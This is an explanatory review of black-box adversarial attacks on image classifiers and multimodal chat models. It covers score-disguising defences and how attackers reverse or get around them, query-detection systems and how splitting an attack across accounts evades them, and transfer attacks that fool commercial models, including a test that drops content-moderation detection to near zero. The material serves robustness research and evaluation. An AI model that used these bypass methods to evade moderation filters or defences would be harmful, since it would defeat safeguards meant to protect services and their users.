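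An attacker who knows the interval length can undo the reflection, apart from the small calibration adjustment, by subtracting the reported lead from $2c$. An attacker who only suspects a trick can try moving in the opposite direction. In an untargeted test by Chen and colleagues, this reduced accuracy after 100 queries from 81.36 to 57.31 per cent. They therefore designed a second version, in which the reported lead follows a sine-like curve that rises and falls. It kept accuracy at 76.41 per cent under the same reversed attack.

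Two teams have since found a way around the sine version. The attacker follows the reported loss downhill until progress stops, then uphill until it stops again, and keeps alternating. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, call this the Pendulum attack and report that it improves success rates by more than 35 per cent. Fu and colleagues tested the same idea alongside two other modifications of the Square Attack that sometimes accept a change that seems to hurt the attack. The table gives the remaining accuracy of RegNet-Y, an ImageNet network, after untargeted attacks with a bound of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. The test used only images that the undefended network classified correctly.

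| Attack | No defence | Input noise of 0.02 | AAA, sine | AAA, reflection | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.1% | 53.8% | 61.7% | 79.9% | 76.4% |
| Alternating direction | 6.9% | 58.2% | 41.5% | 17.5% | 77.7% |
| Occasional bad steps | 32.4% | 56.3% | 62.1% | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Bad steps, fewer over time | 61.5% | 58.4% | 62.6% | 68.5% | 66.3% |

The last column shows results for the defence that Fu and colleagues propose. It divides each interval into narrow strips. In every other strip the reported lead rises as the true lead rises, and in the strips between it falls as the true lead rises, so an attacker can't tell from a rise or fall alone whether a change helped. The lowest accuracy in the column is 66.3 per cent, which is higher than the lowest for any other defence in the table.

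That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the attack that produced it is weak and left even the *undefended* network with an accuracy of 61.5 per cent. An attacker who knows the settings can also reverse the disguise. If $r$ is the distance of the true lead above the bottom of its interval, the service reports $1.8 + 0.7r$ above the bottom in one kind of strip and $1.8 - 0.3r$ in the other. The first is never below 1.8 and the second is never above it, so the attacker can tell which formula applies and solve for $r$. A true lead of 5, for example, appears as either 5.3 or 0.3, and the attacker can recover 5 from either value. None of the four attacks in the table recovers the true lead in this way.

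Label-only attacks are a simpler way around the defence, which Fu and colleagues acknowledge has no effect on them. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, untargeted RayS succeeded on 67.6 per cent of ImageNet images within 1,000 queries, at a tighter bound of 0.03. That is about twice the success rate of the best score-based attack against the Dashed Line Defense, with fewer queries, though on a different network. Disguising scores may therefore add little protection against untargeted attacks. It matters more against targeted attacks, which are much harder to carry out using only labels.

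### Other ways of disturbing the search

Dashtbani and colleagues multiply all the logits by a random factor for each query. This keeps the label but changes the apparent margin between queries of the same image. They report that it improves robustness against the Square Attack by up to 80 per cent, and they tested attackers who average repeated queries. An attacker who sees every score precisely may not need to average. In the cat picture, the logits of cat, fox and truck are 3, 2 and 1. A factor of 0.5 shrinks truck's gap to cat from 2 to 1 and fox's from 1 to 0.5, but truck's gap is still twice fox's. The attacker could also cancel the factor by dividing the gap by the spread of the logits, which would give a stable measure of progress.

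*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, from October 2026, argues that attackers can defeat random defences by averaging, and proposes a deterministic defence. For each query, the service looks for altered probabilities that keep the top label, stay close to the true probabilities, and make the gradient the attacker sees point as far as possible from the true one. The paper reports no loss of accuracy and better robustness than earlier defences on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including against adaptive attacks.

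An attacker who knew that a gradient pointed exactly the wrong way could use it as well as the true one, so the defence depends on the attacker not recognising the pattern. The defence also computes the altered scores from the model's own slopes, which the true scores at that input don't reveal. The upper limit in the earlier inequality therefore doesn't apply, and the altered scores could in principle help an attacker more than the true ones.

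### Changing the model by adversarial training

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. This moves the decision boundary away from the training images, so it can remove some adversarial examples within the bound and make the rest harder to find. TRADES, a variant, balances accuracy on ordinary images against keeping predictions steady when the images change slightly.

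Yuan and colleagues tested targeted label-only attacks on CIFAR-10 networks trained in both ways. The table gives success rates within 5,000 queries at an L-infinity bound of 0.03.

| Attack | Undefended | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 51.8% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| BounceAttack | 69.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| GuidedRay | 81.0% | 5.7% | 5.7% |

Unlike the score defences, adversarial training greatly reduces the success of label-only attacks. But in tests by Chen and colleagues, adversarially trained networks were about 8 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 11 on ImageNet, and training took several times as much computation. The gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 3.52 to 11.00 per cent on CIFAR-10 but fell slightly on ImageNet.

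GuidedRay's success rate of 5.7 per cent may understate how many images have an adversarial example for their target class, because the attack may have run out of queries. Against the adversarially trained network, its success rate was 2.6 per cent after 1,000 queries, 4.8 per cent after 3,000 and 5.7 per cent after 5,000, so it was still rising. The attack may also have missed adversarial examples because it changes every value by the same amount and had only one photograph of the target class. A low success rate can occur even when adversarial examples remain. AAA, for example, kept targeted attacks at a similarly low rate while leaving practically all the adversarial examples in place.

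An attack with full access is a stronger test of whether adversarial examples exist, because it has the exact gradient and no query limit. It would bypass AAA completely, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Yuan and colleagues did not run such an attack on their two defended networks, so their results don't show how much of the improvement comes from robustness and how much from making the search harder.

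Gradient attacks can also make a network look more robust than it is. On the MNIST network that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested, the Square Attack succeeded on most of the images on which projected gradient descent had failed. A tester with full access should therefore also run query attacks, and count an image as robust only if every attack fails. An untried attack might still succeed, so the share of images counted as robust is an upper estimate.

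### The value of a higher attack cost

Supporters of score-based defences reply that real attackers face practical limits. Chen and colleagues stress that the attacker doesn't know which defence the service uses, and needs queries to identify it and skilled work to design a response. They also argue that label-only attacks need thousands of queries where score-based attacks need dozens, and that attacks using surrogates require training data that outsiders seldom have. On this view, a defence that makes an attack impractical is useful even if a patient attacker could defeat it.

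The argument is strongest when each attack has a small query budget, either because the service charges for queries or because it detects related ones. Fu and colleagues point out that such detection forces attackers to use their queries efficiently. GuidedRay's success rate on the undefended CIFAR-10 network more than doubled between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, so withholding the scores would be a much more effective defence at the 1,000-query limit.

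The argument is weaker when it relies on secrecy. An attacker who identifies a service's defence once can use the same countermeasure on every image. Publication makes this even easier, since the alternating attack needs only a small change to the Square Attack. Noise and adversarial training depend less on secrecy, because an attacker who knows about them still has to make repeated queries or find one of the remaining adversarial examples.

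## Attacks on commercial services and what limits them

Nearly all the measurements so far come from networks that researchers ran on their own machines. The operator of a commercial service may keep the list of classes secret, change the model without notice, charge for queries and watch for suspicious ones.

### Early demonstrations on image services

In 2018 Ilyas and colleagues reported the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a service that labels pictures. The service gave a photograph of skiers labels such as "skiing" and "ski". Using their attack for top-k scores, the researchers targeted "dog", which was not among the original labels. The altered picture still looked like the skiers, but its top label was "dog", with 91 per cent confidence. The L-infinity bound was 0.1, twice the bound in their ImageNet tests. They showed only one image and gave no query count, so the demonstration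 shows that such an attack was possible but not how often it would succeed.

The service also labelled the altered picture "snow" (84 per cent), "winter" (67) and "ice" (65). A service that gives a picture several labels can add the target label while keeping those for the original scene. The attack then succeeds if the program using the service acts only on the top label, but fails if the program searches for any label related to snow.

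Liu and colleagues attacked Clarifai by transfer, so they needed no queries to compute their examples. Ilyas and colleagues put the success rate of the targeted examples at 18 per cent and contrast it with the much higher rates of their own query attacks, but they measured those on Inception v3, not on a commercial service.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge ran the Boundary Attack on two other Clarifai models, one for brands and one for celebrities, using only the top name the service returned. They showed a handful of examples. The test was untargeted, since any wrong or missing name counted as a success. These results date from 2016 to 2018 and don't show how the same services would respond now.

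### What services return

The examples that Ilyas and colleagues gave in 2018 cover most of the levels of feedback compared in earlier sections.

| Service in 2018 | Output | Corresponding feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifai's filter for explicit pictures | probability that the picture is explicit | all scores, for two classes |
| Google Cloud Vision | up to ten labels with confidence values | top-k scores |
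| Google Photos | labels without confidence values | ordered labels |

Models that accept both images and text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, don't fit this scheme neatly. The user submits a picture with a question, and the model writes an answer by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Some programming interfaces have offered the probabilities of the most likely tokens. For a question with a one-word answer, these would work like top-k scores. An ordinary chat page shows only the text.

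The best-known recent attacks on these models rely on transfer from surrogate models, usually versions of CLIP. They submit only the finished image, so withholding token probabilities does not affect them.

### Judging success when the output is text

A written answer has no predicted label to compare with a target class. Researchers therefore usually choose a target *picture* and test whether the model describes the altered image as it would describe the target. If $D(x)$ is the model's description of picture $x$, and $s$ is a similarity score between 0 and 1, the attack on image $x$ with target picture $x_t$ succeeds when

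$$s\big(D(x'),\,D(x_t)\big) > \tau, \qquad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

A second language model usually acts as the judge and supplies $s$. The success rate then depends on the judge, its instructions and the threshold $\tau$, as well as on the attack.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, set the threshold at 0.3. Their instructions tell the judge to give 0.3 to 0.5 to texts that share a general theme but describe different things, and at least 0.5 to texts with the same subject. Under this rule, a description of a dog in a park might count as a success when the target picture shows a cat in a garden. The researchers also report how the success rate of their attack, M-Attack, changes with the threshold on 1,000 images:

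| Threshold | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

About a quarter of the GPT-4o images count as successes at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5. The share that reached the target, in the sense used for classifiers, is probably closer to 61 per cent than to 87.

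The researchers also checked the descriptions against keywords. People listed several for each target picture, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and GPT-4o looked for them or close synonyms in the description. In the main test of 100 images, 82 per cent of GPT-4o's descriptions matched at least a quarter of the keywords, 54 per cent at least half, and 13 per cent all of them. The quarter-of-keywords measure includes some accidental matches. In a later test on GPT-6 Astra, 13 to 14 per cent of descriptions met it under an older attack that, according to the judge, succeeded on at most 2 per cent of images.

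*SGHA-Attack* (2026), another paper on transfer, separates making the model describe the picture wrongly from making it describe the target. It reports that M-Attack fooled Claude 3.5 on 52 per cent of images but achieved the target on only 7 per cent. Li and colleagues had reported 29 per cent for the same model, but they found 5.5 per cent at a threshold of 0.5. That is close to the stricter figure of 7 per cent, so much of the difference between 29 and 7 per cent may come from how the papers define success.

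### Results on GPT, Claude and Gemini

In their main tests, Li and colleagues used 100 images and an L-infinity bound of 16/255 (about 0.063). At the 0.3 threshold, M-Attack succeeded on 95 per cent of images against GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and on 94 per cent against o1, a reasoning model. Its success rate was 78 per cent against Gemini 2.0 and 29 per cent against Claude 3.5.

Two papers test M-Attack again on newer models, alongside their own attacks. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents M-Attack-V2, which averages the surrogates' gradients over several crops of the image to make them less erratic. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents O-Attack, which compares pictures and captions at several late layers of the surrogates instead of only the last. Both papers use the same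 norm bound as the original M-Attack.

| Model | Images | Threshold | M-Attack | Newer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 0.3 | 40% | 60% (M-Attack-V2) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100 | 0.3 | 40% | 61% (M-Attack-V2) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 0.3 | 85% | 97% (M-Attack-V2) |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 29.1% | 77.2% (O-Attack) |
| Claude 4.6 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 42.8% | 81.6% (O-Attack) |
| Gemini 3.1 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 38.2% | 80.9% (O-Attack) |

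Newer models are not consistently harder to attack. M-Attack did much worse on the GPT-6 models than on GPT-4o, but much better on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude 3.5. The comparison across years is rough because the judge also changed.

The evidence for O-Attack is stronger because it comes from ten times as many images and a stricter threshold. O-Attack averaged 77.1 per cent across ten commercial models, compared with 65.5 per cent for M-Attack-V2, the best of the earlier attacks. Nie and colleagues did not test O-Attack on the GPT-6 models.

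The success rates reported for single models are imprecise. Zhao and colleagues report rates of 60, 68 and 69 per cent on GPT-6 Astra in different parts of their paper, apparently with the same settings. Their figures for GPT-6 Luna range from 58 to 76 per cent. With 100 images, a measured rate of 60 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 50 to 69 per cent. The wording of the models' answers could also vary each time, and providers update the models.

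Tighter bounds reduce the success rate. O-Attack's average success rate on six commercial models was 81.4 per cent at a bound of 16/255, 67.3 per cent at 12/255 and 47.7 per cent at 8/255. At 4/255, no attack that Zhao and colleagues tried exceeded 20 per cent on the GPT-6 models, though adversarial examples may still exist within that bound.

More reasoning did not help the models resist attack. Nie and colleagues found that O-Attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 64 per cent of images without reasoning and on 70 per cent with high reasoning effort. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning takes place only in text, and that a reasoning model and its non-reasoning counterpart have similar vision components. If so, the model has already misread the image when it starts to reason. Zhao and colleagues found that o3, another reasoning model, sometimes noticed odd traces in the image but still gave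 an answer that fitted the target.

The effect also doesn't depend on one particular question. When Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models questions about the original pictures, O-Attack reduced the models' average accuracy from 60.7 to 16.1 per cent. Nor is the effect limited to programming interfaces. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples from the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude, including a panda that all three describe as a dog, though the paper presents these as illustrations and they don't measure a success rate.

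The most practical test concerned content moderation, where someone might want to cause a mistake. Nie and colleagues asked models whether pictures contained violence, sexual content, illegal activity or shocking material. O-Attack reduced the average detection rate from 76.3 to 9.1 per cent on GPT-5.5 and from 65.7 to 1.0 per cent on Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker needs the model to answer "safe", which is one of only two possible answers, so the result provides little evidence about reaching one class among thousands.

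Comparisons of success rates between papers can be unreliable. Zhao and colleagues ran SGHA-Attack on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found success rates of 1 to 3 per cent, while the paper that introduced the attack reports 26 per cent on Claude 3.5. Zhao and colleagues could not get the pictures that guide the original attack and used a substitute, which may explain part of the gap.

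### The price of queries

An attack that learns from a service's answers has to pay for them. In 2018, according to Ilyas and colleagues, Clarifai charged at least 2.40 dollars per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. Ignoring that allowance, their median query counts convert as follows:

| Feedback | Median queries | Cost at the 2018 rate |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top label and its score | 49,624 | $119 |
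| Top label only | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

These costs are converted from query counts on Inception v3, so they are not the costs of real attacks. The price used is also eight years old, but at any flat rate per query the costs are proportional to the query counts.

The newer algorithms have made cost less of an obstacle. At the old rate, GuidedRay's limit of 5,000 queries would cost $12, and HopSkipJump's limit of 20,000 would cost $48. These prices would hardly deter an attacker who expects to gain more than that from one successful image, though many attempts fail within these limits and the attacker pays for those too.

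Rate limits can restrict an attack more than prices do. At one query per second, 11,550 queries take a little over three hours, while 2.7 million take a month. During that month, the operator might update the model and move the decision boundary. *SGHA-Attack* cites high costs and rate limits as constraints on its own tests of commercial models.

### Detecting repeated queries

The queries in a query attack resemble one another, so an operator can look for an attack by comparing each new query with earlier ones. With an L-infinity bound of 0.05, any two images within this bound of the same original differ by at most 0.1 at each value, and an NES probe typically changes each value by only about 0.001. Two unrelated photographs differ by far more.

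Such a detector first reduces each picture to a *fingerprint*, a short record that changes little when the picture changes slightly. It then compares the new fingerprint with the stored ones and raises an alarm when the similarity passes a threshold.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed a detector of this type in 2019. It computes the fingerprint with a neural network trained to give similar pictures similar outputs. The detector keeps the fingerprints of each account's past queries and calculates the average distance from a new query's fingerprint to the $k$ nearest stored ones. A small average means the account has sent many near-copies of one picture.

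*Blacklight* (2020) computes the fingerprint without a neural network. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, cuts the picture into short overlapping runs of pixels, and computes a hash of each run, a code that almost certainly changes if any value in the run changes. It keeps a fixed number of these hashes and looks for earlier pictures that share many of them. Rounding removes most tiny changes, and the short runs limit the effect of larger ones. Successive queries in the Square Attack, for example, differ only in one or two small squares, so most of the hashes stay the same. Because Blacklight compares queries across accounts, it can still match an attacker's new queries to earlier ones after the attacker opens a new account.

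The *detection delay* is the number of queries an attacker can make before the alarm. A detector that averages over 50 earlier queries can't respond before the 51st. If every alarm closes an account and erases its query record, an attack with 11,550 queries would use about 226 accounts, and one with 2.7 million would use about 53,000. Withholding scores increases the number of queries an attacker needs, so it and the detection of repeated queries reinforce each other. A detector that needs only one match can raise an alarm at the second query, but it is more likely to flag honest users.

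Honest users also send similar pictures, such as several shots of the same scene, frames from a video, or edited versions of one photograph. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of honest queries, a service that receives a million of them a day would have 1,000 false alarms daily. If the errors were independent, a customer who sends 1,000 pictures would have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one false alarm. Closing accounts at the first alarm would therefore drive away the heaviest users, but waiting for several alarms gives attackers more queries.

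Attackers have defeated some of these detectors by adapting to them. Even a perfect detector would not stop a transfer attack, because the attacker may submit only one picture, which leaves the detector nothing to compare it with.

### When some queries cost more than others

Attacks are usually compared by their total number of queries, but some queries may matter much more to an attacker than others. For example, if a service blocks prohibited pictures and closes accounts that upload too many of them, only the queries flagged as prohibited put the attacker's account at risk.

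Counting only flagged queries changes the comparison between score-based and label-only attacks. A score-based attack that starts from the prohibited picture gets the label "prohibited" for every query until it succeeds. A label-only attack such as HopSkipJump works at the decision boundary, where about half of its probes fall on the permitted side. If the query counts from ImageNet carried over, the Square Attack's median of 2,859 queries would include 2,858 flagged ones, and 20,000 HopSkipJump queries would include about 10,000. The label-only attacker would then have about 3.5 times as many flagged queries as the score-based attacker, compared with about 7 times as many queries overall.

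### Do real attackers use these methods?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that actual attackers defeat machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore given adversarial examples low priority. The team, which came from both industry and universities, searched the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reported failures) and found no incident they could trace to adversarial examples.

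Apruzzese and colleagues then examined a working detector of phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages. According to the slides for their 2023 talk, most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. Among a small number of the others, they found tricks that had been known for decades.

The sample contained only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so a page that made it confidently return the wrong answer would not have appeared. Label-only attacks would be more likely to appear, because their results usually lie close to the decision boundary. The incident database may also miss successful adversarial images, because they can look like ordinary errors. On their closing slide, the researchers ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

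Apruzzese and colleagues' argument about cost is stronger. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. The winning team was the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so saving queries may have taken more human time. Only three of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour.

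Deployed systems also include other components that make the model harder to attack. Facebook's spam detection, another of their case studies, has several layers, and the first ones are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. The system's response depends on several layers and isn't immediate, so an attacker can't easily tell which query caused it. It would be difficult even to start an attack that needs a clear label after each query. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues likewise point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models are parts of larger systems.

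Later papers repeat the claim about gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to network intrusion detectors, which outsiders can't normally query. But the paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues as its source for the claim, so it doesn't add independent evidence.

Even if the claim is true, it doesn't rule out query attacks, because many use no gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker might try random changes and keep the best one, which is the idea behind SimBA and the Square Attack.

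Another reason for doubt is that few attackers need what these methods provide. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases and finds that some were demonstrations by academics on working systems, with no malicious attacker and no clear motive for one. The skiers labelled "dog" fit that description. A spammer can usually crop a picture, cover part of it or replace it, and does not need to keep every pixel within 0.05 of the original. The norm bound matters mainly to an attacker who has to fool a person and a model with the same image, or who needs to get an image past a filter while preserving its content. Nie and colleagues' moderation test shows that the second goal is technically achievable, but it was also an experiment by researchers.
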